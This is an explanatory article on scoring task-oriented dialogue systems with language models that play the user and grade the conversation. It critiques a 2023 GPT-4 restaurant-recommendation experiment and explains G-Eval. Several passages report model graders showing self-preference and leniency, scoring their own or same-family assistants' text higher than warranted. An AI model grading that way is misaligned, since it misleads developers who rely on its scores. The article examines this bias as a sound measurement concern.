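# Language models that grade their own dialogues: scoring by a simulated user

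## Dialogue systems, simulated users and model graders

A dialogue system is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, usually to complete a task such as booking a table, returning a parcel or finding a train. Most new ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write a plausible continuation of the text it receives. Developers need to know whether each new version of their system is better than the last. Traditionally, they have people talk to the system and then ask them how it went. A newer method replaces those people with a second language model, which plays the customer in a conversation with the system and then scores that conversation, a step called self-scoring. A 2023 experiment in a restaurant setting used self-scoring to rate dialogues separately on four criteria: satisfaction, flexibility, accuracy and contradiction.

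### Why a conversation is hard to score

Researchers often grade machine translation programs by counting the words and phrases that the output shares with a human translation. BLEU is the best-known measure of this kind. The method works poorly for dialogue because many different replies are valid at any point in a conversation. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) rejects a fixed list of correct answers as impractical for this reason.

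Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of an emergency call. The caller reports a break-in, and the reply on record asks when it happened. A dispatcher could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt, or promise to send someone. Those replies share almost no words with the one on record, so a measure based on word overlap, such as BLEU, gives them low scores. When the researchers compared BLEU with people's ratings of 500 replies, the rank correlation was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Adding four more reference replies for each context helped, but none of the eleven automatic measures reached 0.3. These results are for single replies, and in a whole conversation each reply changes what the next one should be, so the reference replies would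 have to cover every course the conversation might take.

People also want different things from the same conversation. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) discusses two telephone agents for train times. One repeats each detail and waits for the caller to confirm it, while the other continues unless the caller objects. The first agent completes more requests, but its conversations take about twice as long, so which agent is better depends on how much the caller minds waiting. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) treats quality as mainly subjective, with different groups of users preferring different kinds of interaction.

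In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people worked with language models on maths problems or on documents, then rated the experience from 1 to 10. For documents, 186 pairs of people had worked on the same topic with the same model. The two ratings differed in 78.5% of the pairs, and by more than one point in 41.9%. Some of that spread is presumably due to people using the scale differently, but it does mean that an assistant doesn't really have a single "true" score.

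### From questionnaires to simulated users

Walker and colleagues proposed basing the weight of each measure on user satisfaction. After a conversation, the user fills in a survey about the system, which yields a satisfaction score. The evaluator separately measures task success (how much of the required information the two sides exchanged correctly, adjusted for chance) and the effort involved, such as the number of turns or corrections. A linear regression then finds the weights with which success and effort best predict satisfaction. In their illustration, which uses invented data, corrections had about twice the weight of task success, and the quick agent scored higher. With these weights, a developer can score more conversations without surveying users, though the researchers warned against applying the weights to other tasks.

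Somebody still had to hold the conversations, so researchers built simulated users out of rules and statistics. A widely used design is the agenda-based simulator, which Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues presented in 2007 in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. (A POMDP is a statistical model for choosing actions under uncertainty.) The simulator starts with a goal, such as a central bar that serves beer, and a list of facts to obtain, such as the address and telephone number. It turns these into a stack of things to say and takes the next one off the top. If the system offers a wine bar, the simulator puts a correction on top of the stack and says that next. The researchers trained a dialogue system on tens of thousands of such conversations. When 40 people then tried the system, 145 of 160 conversations ended with a suitable venue. The score used in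 training came from a formula rather than from the simulated user's opinion of the service. It gave 20 points for success and subtracted one for every turn.

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* that agenda-based simulators depend on rules handwritten for one domain and sound little like people. Several of the same researchers had already proposed in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) that a simulated user should predict how satisfied a real user would be at each point, as well as what that user would do next.

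Language models made both simulated users and graders much easier to build. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and served one narrow purpose. A developer can now create a simulated user for almost any task by writing a prompt, the instructions given to a language model. The survey also counts a language model that grades answers as a user simulation, since it imitates how users judge what they read. Simulating users with language models is now common, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) advises developers that tests of conversational agents often need a second model to play the user.

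The most obvious reason to simulate users is cost. In a study by Dou and colleagues, a conversation with a person cost $5.33 for maths tutoring and $6.50 for document writing. A conversation with a language model as the user cost between $0.02 and $0.17, depending on the task and how elaborate the prompt was. Comparing 18 assistants on 50 maths problems each would take 900 conversations, which would cost roughly $4,800 with people. With simulated users that have detailed personal profiles, it would cost $81, or $0.09 per conversation.

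Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, point out that a study with real users is hard to repeat on a new system, because even the same person behaves differently the second time, having learned from the first. A developer can run a simulated user on the new system with the same instructions as before.

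### Three jobs, and two ways of grading oneself

An automated evaluation has three roles. The assistant is the dialogue system under test. The simulated user is a language model instructed to play the person talking to the assistant. The grader is the model, or the prompt given to a model, that scores the dialogue.

In Dou and colleagues' scheme, the simulated user writes each message from a description of the user's situation and goal, a writing style, and the conversation so far. The assistant has the conversation but must not have the description, because with all the user's wishes from the start it could do the task without any conversation. After the last turn, the grader receives either the whole dialogue or only its product, such as the finished document.

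Anthropic suggests other kinds of grader for a conversation with a customer who wants a refund. Ordinary code checks that the refund went through and that the conversation stayed within ten turns, and a language model assesses whether the agent showed empathy. Model graders can handle open-ended conversation, but their scores vary from run to run, and someone has to calibrate them against human ratings.

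One model can do two or all three of the jobs. It is then grading itself, which can mean two different things.

The model that grades a dialogue may also have written the user's turns, in which case it is scoring a conversation it helped to steer. How clearly the simulated user states its request, how soon it reveals its goal and when it gives up all affect how good the assistant looks. This is self-scoring even if the assistant runs on another company's model. The model may give the score while still playing the user, or under a separate grader prompt that presents the dialogue as a transcript to assess. *AutoSim* (2026) cites earlier findings that changing only the model that plays the user shifts an assistant's measured success rate by about nine percentage points.

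The model that grades a dialogue may have written the assistant's turns, whether or not it also simulated the user. It is then grading its own answers and may show self-preference, a tendency to score its own text higher than the quality warrants. The same risk exists without a simulated user, for example when a model grades stored conversations between real customers and an assistant that runs on that model.

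Both kinds of self-grading occur together in *Claw-Eval* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents. In its multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 plays the user, grades the result and is also one of the assistants under test. The researchers replaced both the simulated user and the grader and ran every conversation again. Changing only the grader would have left the first model's behaviour as the user in the transcripts. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, Claude's score (the percentage of tasks on which it succeeded in all of three attempts) fell from 68.4 to 50.0, and the scores of the two other assistants also fell. The researchers explain that simulated users release information at different rates and that graders differ in leniency, the tendency to score higher than people do. Scores from different pairings of simulated user and grader are therefore not comparable.

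Keeping the jobs apart seems easier to prescribe than to do. The framework of *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the assistant, the simulated user and the grader to come from different model families. In its main experiment, however, one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro both plays the user and grades, and a Gemini 3.1 Pro model is among the 17 assistants. The researchers kept the grading instructions out of the simulated user's prompt and tried a DeepSeek model as a replacement grader. By the reasoning in *Claw-Eval*, replacing only the grader does not fix the part of the problem that comes from the simulated user.

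### Rating scales and correlation

Graders often score on a scale from 1 to 5, which means little unless each number is defined. On the satisfaction scale published by Sun and colleagues in 2021, 1 means that the system neither understood nor met the request, 2 that it understood but did not help, 3 that it helped in part or explained how to get help, 4 that it met the request with some wasted words or turns, and 5 that it met the request completely and efficiently. Raters using this scale gave a 3 to about 83% of user turns and a 5 to about 0.5%, though the researchers had picked dialogues with signs of negative emotion. The scores are ordered, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal, so going from 4 to 5 may take much more improvement than going from 2 to 3.

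Researchers test whether a model's scores can replace a person's by having both rate the same dialogues and calculating the correlation between their scores, a number between −1 and 1. This correlation, which has three common versions, is the usual measure of human agreement, meaning how closely a grader's scores follow human ratings.

Pearson's *r* measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Its numerator is the sum, over all dialogues, of (the person's score − the person's average) × (the model's score − the model's average). Its denominator is the square root of (the sum of the person's squared differences from their average × the sum of the model's squared differences from its average).

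Spearman's *ρ* is Pearson's *r* calculated on the ranks of the scores, so it depends only on their order. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)], where *n* is the number of dialogues and *d* is the difference between a dialogue's two ranks.

Kendall's *τ* is the number of pairs of dialogues that the person and the model put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs (again assuming no ties).

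Suppose a person and a model each score five dialogues from 1 to 5, with half points allowed:

| Dialogue | Person | Model | Rank in both lists (1 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The person's average is 2.5 and the model's is 3.5. The differences from the average are the same in both columns: −1.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.5. Their products add up to 5, the divisor is √(5 × 5) = 5, and Pearson's *r* is 1. Every *d* is zero, so Spearman's *ρ* is 1. All ten pairs are in the same order, so Kendall's *τ* is 1.

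All three measures show perfect agreement, even though the model scored every dialogue one point too high. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the order of the dialogues nor the linear relationship between the two sets of scores, so correlations of this kind cannot detect leniency. A developer who only wants to know which of two assistants is better can still use the scores, provided that the grader overrates both by the same amount. But a developer who releases any assistant with an average above 3 would release this one, which averaged 3.5 from the model and 2.5 from the person. Reporting the average difference between the two sets of scores, here one point, next to the correlation would reveal the problem.

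*GAUGE* (2026), a study of graders for conversations with simulated users, found that a Claude grader scored Claude assistants higher than a GPT grader did. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two graders was 0.75 points wider for Claude assistants than for other assistants. The graders' rankings of the assistants still had an agreement of 0.92.

The three coefficients also differ when agreement is less than perfect. If the model in the example had swapped two neighbours, giving C a 4 and D a 3.5, Pearson's *r* would be 0.95, Spearman's *ρ* 0.90 and Kendall's *τ* 0.80. A grader with a *τ* of 0.80 is therefore not necessarily worse than one with a *ρ* of 0.90.

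## The 2023 restaurant experiment that used the four scores

In *Extracting User Needs with Chat-GPT for Dialogue Recommendation* (2023), Sato, Nakajima and two colleagues, all at Meiji University in Japan, wanted a chatbot that finds out what a customer needs by asking questions. In most conversational recommendation systems, a language model does the talking and a separate program picks the items. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 for both. Their main idea was to add a second copy of GPT-4, which they call the controller, to supervise the copy that talks to the customer. The four scores come from a short test of whether the controller helped.

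### A controller, an assistant and a simulated user

A developer could simply write a fixed list of questions into the assistant's prompt. Sato and colleagues expected this to make the conversations rigid and the users less satisfied. Their controller instead gives the assistant general guidance as the conversation goes along and leaves the actual questions to the assistant. It never addresses the user. According to the prompts in the paper, a conversation about restaurants runs roughly like this:

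1. The controller writes an instruction for an opening question. Its prompt recommends starting with the user's daily life and turning to their needs later.
2. The assistant turns the instruction into a question. It may output only direct questions, and if it has no instruction it must think of the best question itself.
3. The simulated user answers.
4. The controller receives the question and the answer and decides whether the assistant has learned enough. If so, it outputs "Yes" and tells the assistant to set out the user's needs. If not, it outputs "No" and the questions continue.

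The controller's prompt suggests four topics: the purpose of the meal, the company, conditions to avoid and the budget. It also encourages the controller to come up with others. In the paper's example dialogue, the assistant also asked about priorities and confirmed the schedule, neither of which is on the list. The controller can also correct the assistant's draft question if it doesn't serve the purpose or doesn't fit the flow of the conversation.

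The researchers needed a simulated user because the system asks the questions in this experiment, while in the public datasets the user asks and the system responds. They had GPT-4 play a customer and gave it five facts about him: he is male, 24 years old and an engineer, his favourite food is Italian, and he is looking for a restaurant for company get-togethers.

That description has little detail for a test of whether an assistant can discover someone's needs. It contains no budget, location, number of guests or food allergies, so when the assistant asks about the budget, GPT-4 has to invent one. The agenda-based simulators of the 2000s started from a written goal, and a program could check the outcome against it. Here, GPT-4 makes up most of the customer's needs during the conversation, which is the only record of them.

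The simulated user also has two unusual instructions. One is "Please make statements that are sometimes contradictory", which, according to the prompt, tests whether the assistant can deal with a user's inconsistencies. The other is to answer with some randomness, for example by talking about other things as well as the question asked.

It is hard to know how much contradiction the word "sometimes" produces. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had three newer models continue real meetings and debates, writing every participant's lines. With an ordinary prompt, the models produced far fewer misunderstandings, interruptions and similar lapses than the people had. When the prompt listed ten such behaviours and asked for them about as often as in the conversation so far, the models produced too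 many. Simulating one restaurant customer is simpler than simulating a whole meeting, but models probably still have difficulty getting the frequency right. Sato and colleagues don't report how many contradictions their simulated user made, so some dialogues may have had several and others none.

The researchers used GPT-4, through the ChatGPT website, as the controller, the assistant and the simulated user. The simulated user also graded the conversation, so GPT-4 was scoring a dialogue in which it had written both sides.

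### How the simulated user gave its scores

After a conversation, the researchers gave the dialogue history back to the simulated user and asked it for a score from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria. They justified this by citing G-Eval, a method in which GPT-4 grades generated text, as evidence that GPT-4's scores come closer to human ratings than conventional measures do. The paper defines the criteria as follows:

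- **Satisfaction** is about "whether the user was satisfied with the dialogue".
- **Flexibility** is about "whether you were able to compose a tactful flow of dialogue" that takes up what the user has said.
- **Accuracy** is about "whether we were able to accurately identify user needs" and put the information in order.
- **Contradiction** is about "whether you were able to successfully approach the user's statement" by drawing attention to any hidden inconsistencies.

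The name of the last criterion, contradiction, is misleading, because by this definition a 5 means that the inconsistencies were handled well. Anyone who saw only the results table could easily conclude that the controller had made the conversations more contradictory.

A bigger problem is that the definitions are inconsistent about whom they describe. Satisfaction concerns "the user", flexibility and contradiction concern "you", and accuracy concerns "we". The model answering these questions is playing the user, so the flexibility question, read literally, is about whether the customer responded tactfully to his own remarks. Sato and colleagues presumably mean the assistant. But "we" could mean the assistant alone, the assistant and the controller, or both sides of the conversation. If it means both sides, a customer who had explained himself clearly might reasonably give "us" a 5 for accuracy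 even if the assistant had done little.

The paper does not include the scoring prompt, so GPT-4 may have received clearer wording than this. It also does not define the points on the scale, whereas Sun and colleagues defined them for satisfaction in 2021. Without definitions, one model could give a dialogue a 4 for flexibility and another could give the same dialogue a 3.

Without the scoring prompt, it is also unclear how far GPT-4 was still speaking as the customer when it gave the scores. The description suggests that it was, since the researchers "ask the user" to score. If they did this in the same chat window, the earlier instructions to be random and sometimes contradictory were still in the model's context. Nothing in the printed prompt limits those instructions to the conversation, so they could have affected the scores too.

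### The results, and an oddity in the averages

The researchers compared their system with GPT-4 without the controller. Each system talked to a simulated user, and the paper gives averages over "the five dialogue data", which presumably means five dialogues per system.

| Criterion | With controller | GPT-4 alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Flexibility | 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
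| Accuracy | 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The controller does better on all four scores, and by more than a point on contradiction. Sato and colleagues concluded that their system can form dialogues "that are highly satisfactory for the user".

Four of the eight averages (4.7, 4.9, 3.9 and 4.1) are impossible if GPT-4 gave one whole-number score per dialogue. The average of five whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.2. For example, a total of 23 gives 4.6 and a total of 24 gives 4.8, so no total gives 4.7.

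Brown and Heathers (2016) applied this check, which they call the GRIM test, to psychology articles whose averages came from whole-number scales. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 had at least one average that did not fit the stated number of participants. They obtained the data behind nine of these articles and found at least one reporting error in each.

But an error is only one possible explanation for the restaurant figures. GPT-4 may have given half points, such as 4.5, which the paper doesn't rule out. Or the researchers may have had it score each dialogue twice and averaged the results. Either would allow every figure in the table. They may also have used more than five dialogues, since all eight averages are possible with nine or more whole-number scores behind each, but not with fewer. Sato and colleagues don't say which of these happened.

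*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute that depended on the same kind of detail. Critics had found impossible averages in experiments on whether men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal. The researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible. The commentary recommends stating a failed check conditionally and does not treat it as proof of fabrication. In the restaurant table, four averages are wrong if each comes from five whole-number scores. Otherwise, the restaurant paper has left out part of how it produced the scores.

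### How much five dialogues can show

The paper used only five dialogues per system and does not report how much the scores varied from dialogue to dialogue. Without that information, nobody can calculate how uncertain the differences are, but assuming a spread gives a rough estimate.

Suppose the restaurant scores had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average) of 0.7 for both systems. This number is an assumption based on *UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) and does not come from the restaurant experiment. Bernard and Balog had several simulated users talk to five chatbots that recommend films, with 100 dialogues for each pairing. The spreads they report next to the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, are mostly between 0.4 and 0.9.

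The standard error of the difference is the amount by which the gap between two averages would typically vary if someone repeated the experiment. For two groups of five it is

√(0.7²/5 + 0.7²/5) = √0.196 ≈ 0.44 points.

A 95% confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values for the true difference, extends about 2.31 standard errors (about one point) in each direction for groups of this size. The table below also shows the intervals for a smaller and a larger spread. If an interval includes zero, the controller may have made no difference to the score.

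| Criterion | Difference | Interval if spread is 0.4 | Interval if spread is 0.7 | Interval if spread is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.5 | −0.08 to 1.08 | −0.52 to 1.52 | −0.81 to 1.81 |
| Flexibility | 1.0 | 0.42 to 1.58 | −0.02 to 2.02 | −0.31 to 2.31 |
| Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.12 to 1.28 | −0.32 to 1.72 | −0.61 to 2.01 |
| Contradiction | 1.2 | 0.62 to 1.78 | 0.18 to 2.22 | −0.11 to 2.51 |

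The conclusion depends heavily on the spread, which the paper doesn't report. If the spread is 0.4, every difference except the one in satisfaction is clearly above zero. At 0.7, only the difference in contradiction is, and at 0.9, none are.

The two systems can't have quite the same spread, and correcting for this strengthens the case for the controller. Scores cannot exceed 5, so five scores with an average of 4.9 fall short of the maximum by only half a point in total, and their standard deviation can be at most 0.22. If the spread for GPT-4 alone is still 0.7, the interval for flexibility narrows to between 0.14 and 1.86, which excludes zero. The intervals for accuracy and satisfaction still include zero after the same correction. The data therefore give some support to the gains in flexibility and contradiction, but little to the gain in satisfaction, which a restaurant chain would probably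 care about most.

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty. The formula assumes that averages from repeated experiments would follow a bell curve, which the central limit theorem justifies only for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. The formula is especially unsuited to five scores clustered near the top of a scale.

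If the researchers did score each dialogue twice, that would have helped less than holding twice as many dialogues. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models repeatedly scored answers to 29 questions. About 55% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) came from differences between the questions, and about 45% came from the models giving different scores to the same answers. If GPT-4's scores for dialogues vary in the same proportions, scoring each dialogue a second time reduces the standard error of an average by about 12%. Holding five more dialogues and scoring all ten once would reduce it by about 29%.

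The same model scored the same few conversations on all four criteria, and a conversation that went well would probably score higher on all of them. One lucky set of five dialogues could therefore have produced all four differences, so they don't count as four separate successes.

Sato and colleagues left out the uncertainty, but this was normal at the time. Miller (2024) observed in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that error bars were still largely missing from tests in which language models answer questions, and recommended reporting confidence intervals.

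### What the comparison leaves open

Even if GPT-4 still preferred the system with the controller across hundreds of dialogues, it would be unclear why. The paper doesn't include the prompt for GPT-4 alone, and the controller's prompt covers much of what the criteria reward. The controller is told to bring out the user's potential needs, is given a list of useful topics, and is told to have the assistant set out those needs once there is enough information. The accuracy score is for identifying needs and organising information. The controller is also meant to adapt the conversation to the user's answers, which is close to the definition of flexibility.

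If GPT-4 alone had no such instructions, that may be why it scored lower. A better comparison would put the same advice into a single prompt, without a controller. If that assistant also scored 4.8 for accuracy, the advice would explain the score, and a developer could avoid paying to run a second model.

The contradiction score doesn't fit this explanation. The controller's lead is largest on this score, yet neither its prompt nor the assistant's mentions inconsistencies. Perhaps a supervised assistant asks more follow-up questions and so catches more contradictions. Perhaps the simulated user happened to contradict itself more obviously in those five conversations, or strengths elsewhere in the dialogue raised GPT-4's mark for contradiction. Counting the contradictions in each transcript, and how many the assistant pointed out, would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper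 includes only one example dialogue and no such count.

No person talked to either system and scored it, and the paper reports no human scores for the simulated conversations. The claim about highly satisfactory dialogues therefore rests on GPT-4's estimate of how a fictional engineer would feel. GPT-4 also wrote the assistant's lines in both conditions, so a bias toward its own text would raise the scores in both, though not necessarily by the same amount.

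The paper also shows only one customer. A 24-year-old who likes Italian food is easy to please in most cities, and an assistant that does well with him might do badly with someone who has a nut allergy and a tight budget. How the simulated user works can matter as much as who it is. In one comparison by Bernard and Balog, a film chatbot ranked last of five for user satisfaction with an agenda-based simulator, averaging 1.5, but first with a simulator built on a language model, averaging 2.5. Each average came from 100 dialogues, so running more dialogues with the same simulator would not have revealed the disagreement.

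Repeating the original experiment exactly is no longer realistic. The paper names GPT-4 without giving a version, and OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's API, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last versions listed there. Someone could reuse the printed prompts with a newer model, but they would have to write the missing ones, and a different result could be due to the model, the new prompts or chance.

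### The case for the design

Still, the experiment is a sensible way to test an early idea. It needed no participants or dataset, and the simulated user could respond to whatever the assistant asked. A stored conversation can't do this, because its next line answers a question that the new assistant may never have asked. Changing the customer takes a few minutes, since five short lines of the prompt describe his whole character.

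The planted contradictions are the best part of the design. Real customers change their minds or forget what they said, and an assistant fails if it books a quiet restaurant for someone who has since asked for a lively one. But clear contradictions seem to be rare in ordinary talk. Five people checked 1,080 turns of real and simulated meetings and debates for Kamoi and colleagues, and they marked an average of six turns as logical contradictions. At that rate, a developer would have to read about 180 turns to find one. Asking the simulated user to produce contradictions is much quicker. It would be more informative if the prompt also specified which statements should conflict, because the researchers could then check whether the assistant noticed.

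Bernard and Balog recommend using simulation to pick out the most promising systems before people test them. The restaurant experiment would suit this purpose well if it used more dialogues. At the prices that Dou and colleagues paid for simulated users in other tasks, 100 dialogues for each of the two systems would cost between $4 and $34, plus the cost of the controller. With the same assumed spread of 0.7, the standard error of each difference would fall from 0.44 points to about 0.10.

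## How G-Eval gets a score from a language model

Sato and colleagues cited G-Eval as their reason for using GPT-4 as a grader. Liu, Iter and colleagues developed the method at Microsoft and, in *G-EVAL* (2023), tested it on news summaries and single replies in a conversation. G-Eval needs no reference answers, so it can be used for dialogue.

### The prompt, the steps and the form

G-Eval grades one criterion at a time. For the coherence of a news summary, it works like this:

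1. A person writes a task description. It tells the model that it will receive one summary of a news article and must rate it on one metric.
2. The person adds the criterion, with a scale and a definition. Coherence runs from 1 to 5 and means "the collective quality of all sentences". A good summary should be well organised and more than a heap of related facts.
3. The person adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. The model writes its own instructions: find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and give a score from 1 to 5.
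4. The model receives all of this again, now with an article, a summary and a form. The form has the heading "scores ONLY" and a blank after the word "Coherence", where the model puts a number.
5. A program calculates the final score from the probabilities of the possible numbers.

Liu and colleagues call the steps an automatic chain of thought. The name is a little misleading, because a chain of thought is usually a model's reasoning about a particular problem. In G-Eval, the model writes the steps before it has any summary to grade, then uses the same steps for every summary. While grading, it writes only the number. The printed prompt for engagingness, one of the dialogue criteria, includes a step asking for a brief explanation, but the form that follows has no space for one.

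### Why the score is a weighted average

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. At the blank in the form, most of the probability goes to the digits on the scale. G-Eval multiplies each possible score *s* by its probability *p*(*s*) and adds up the results:

score = Σ *p*(*s*) × *s*

Suppose the model rates two summaries as follows:

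| Summary | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Likeliest score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

For summary A, the calculation is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. If the grader reported only its most likely digit, both summaries would get a 4. A's weighted score is higher because the model gave A a higher probability of a 5 and a lower probability of a 3.

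Liu and colleagues introduced the weighting to solve two problems. On some tasks, the model gives most texts the same score, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so its scores correlate poorly with people's ratings. Models also tend to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, which produces many ties.

The weighting does not correct leniency. If the model puts most of its probability on 5 for a summary that people would give a 3, the weighted score is also too high. The weighted score also hides how sure the model was. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scale from 1 to 3, on which a model split evenly between 1 and 3 produces the same weighted score, 2, as a model that is certain of a 2. A developer might want a person to check the text in the first case but not in the second.

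### Twenty answers in place of probabilities

OpenAI did not make GPT-4's token probabilities available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by having GPT-4 answer 20 times at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and at 1 the model picks each token as often as its probability implies. If 2 of the 20 answers are a 3, 12 are a 4 and 6 are a 5, the estimated probabilities are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the score is again 4.2. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) points out that this score is just the average of the answers. That paper uses about 100 answers per text.

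Sampling adds some noise. In the example, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.6, so the average of 20 has a standard error of 0.6/√20, or about 0.13. If two summaries with this spread have true weighted scores that differ by 0.1, averaging 20 answers for each would put them in the wrong order roughly three times in ten, and averaging 100 would do so about one time in eight. The number of answers also adds up, since four criteria at 20 answers each require 80 for every text.

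Researchers now use the name G-Eval for several procedures. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) keeps the 20 answers at temperature 1. *STELLAR-E* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and sets the temperature to 0 to make the scores more reliable. At that temperature the model gives practically the same answer every time, so researchers can't estimate the probabilities from repeated answers. Before comparing two published G-Eval scores, it helps to check whether both are weighted.

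### How well it did in 2023

In their main test, Liu and colleagues used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries, 16 for each of 100 news articles. People had rated each summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. For each article, Liu and colleagues calculated Spearman's *ρ* between G-Eval's scores and people's ratings of the summaries, then averaged the results across articles.

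| Grader | Average *ρ* on SummEval |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap | 0.165 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 |
| GPTScore | 0.417 |
| UniEval | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without the written steps | 0.500 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without probabilities | 0.502 |
| GPT-4 with only a request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.479 |

UniEval, the best earlier method, is a smaller model that treats each criterion as a question about the text. GPT-4 roughly matched it with no description of the task or the criterion. Most of G-Eval's success therefore seems to come from GPT-4 itself. The written steps added 0.014 to the correlation and the weighting added 0.012. The weighting helped GPT-3.5 more, raising its average correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

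On Kendall's *τ*, G-Eval with GPT-4 did worse with the weighting (0.418) than without it (0.446). Liu and colleagues attribute this to ties. A tied pair counts neither for nor against a grader, so a grader that gives two similar summaries the same whole number can't put them in the wrong order. They argue that the higher *τ* without weighting therefore doesn't reflect better judgement. This seems right, but it means *τ* is a poor way to compare a grader that gives whole numbers with one that gives decimals.

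G-Eval's published average correlation is 0.514, but its correlations for the four criteria (0.582, 0.507, 0.506 and 0.547) average 0.536. Recalculating the averages for the other GPT-4 rows gives 0.520 without the steps, 0.519 without probabilities and 0.465 for the bare request. The full method still ranks first, but the bare request now falls just behind UniEval, and describing the criterion looks considerably more useful than either the steps or the weighting.

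In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) could not reproduce the published figures either, even with the GPT-4 answers and code that the G-Eval team released. They also found that the released prompt for fluency asked for a score from 1 to 3, although human raters had used a scale from 1 to 5.

The second test, Topical-Chat, is more relevant to chatbots. It contains 360 replies to 60 conversations, some written by people and some by a language model. Each reply is supposed to draw on an interesting fact, which the grader also receives. People had rated the replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply is based on the fact). G-Eval's average *ρ* was 0.588 with GPT-4 and 0.585 with GPT-3.5, against 0.417 for UniEval.

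That is a large lead, but it nearly disappears with Pearson's *r*, where GPT-4 has 0.575 and UniEval 0.552. UniEval is ahead on coherence and groundedness by that measure. Even the better figure, a *ρ* of 0.588, means that people's ranking of the replies accounts for only about 35% (0.588²) of the variation in G-Eval's ranking.

### Do the written steps help?

Chiang and Lee ran G-Eval again on both datasets with ChatGPT, a cheaper model than GPT-4. On SummEval, the written steps raised Pearson's *r* for three criteria (for coherence, for instance, from 0.344 to 0.450) but lowered it for fluency. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference for three criteria and gave worse results for groundedness. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, since the steps often just paraphrase the definition of the criterion.

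ChatGPT's ratings agreed better with people's when it wrote more than a number. The correlation for coherence rose to 0.635 when ChatGPT analysed the summary before rating it, and to 0.557 when it gave the rating first and explained it afterwards. The second increase is odd, because a model writes from left to right, so the rating can't depend on an explanation that doesn't exist yet. Chiang and Lee suggest that ChatGPT chooses ratings that are easier to explain when it is told that it must explain them, and that these ratings tend to be closer to people's.

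G-Eval was also sensitive to temperature. Its correlation for coherence fell from 0.450 at a temperature of 1 to 0.356 at 0.3. This is probably because a lower temperature makes the sampled answers more alike, which removes much of the information the average is meant to capture. The versions with explanations changed much less.

### From single replies to whole dialogues

For summaries and single replies, G-Eval's results support the claim Sato and colleagues cited them for, but GPT-4 had a different task in the restaurant experiment.

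In the Topical-Chat test, the model graded one reply, with the conversation so far as context, whereas the simulated user in the restaurant experiment graded a whole conversation. Grading a whole conversation requires weighing a good recommendation at the end against three pointless questions at the start, and detecting when the assistant forgets something the customer mentioned several turns earlier. A model could be good at grading single replies and still be bad at both of these tasks.

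G-Eval also uses a separate prompt for each criterion, while self-scoring prompts often cover several at once. The restaurant paper lists four criteria after a single request for scores. If GPT-4 answered them together, it had its earlier scores in view when it produced each new one, so a 5 for satisfaction could make a 5 for flexibility more likely. *STELLAR-E* scores each criterion in a separate run to avoid this effect, which it calls anchoring bias.

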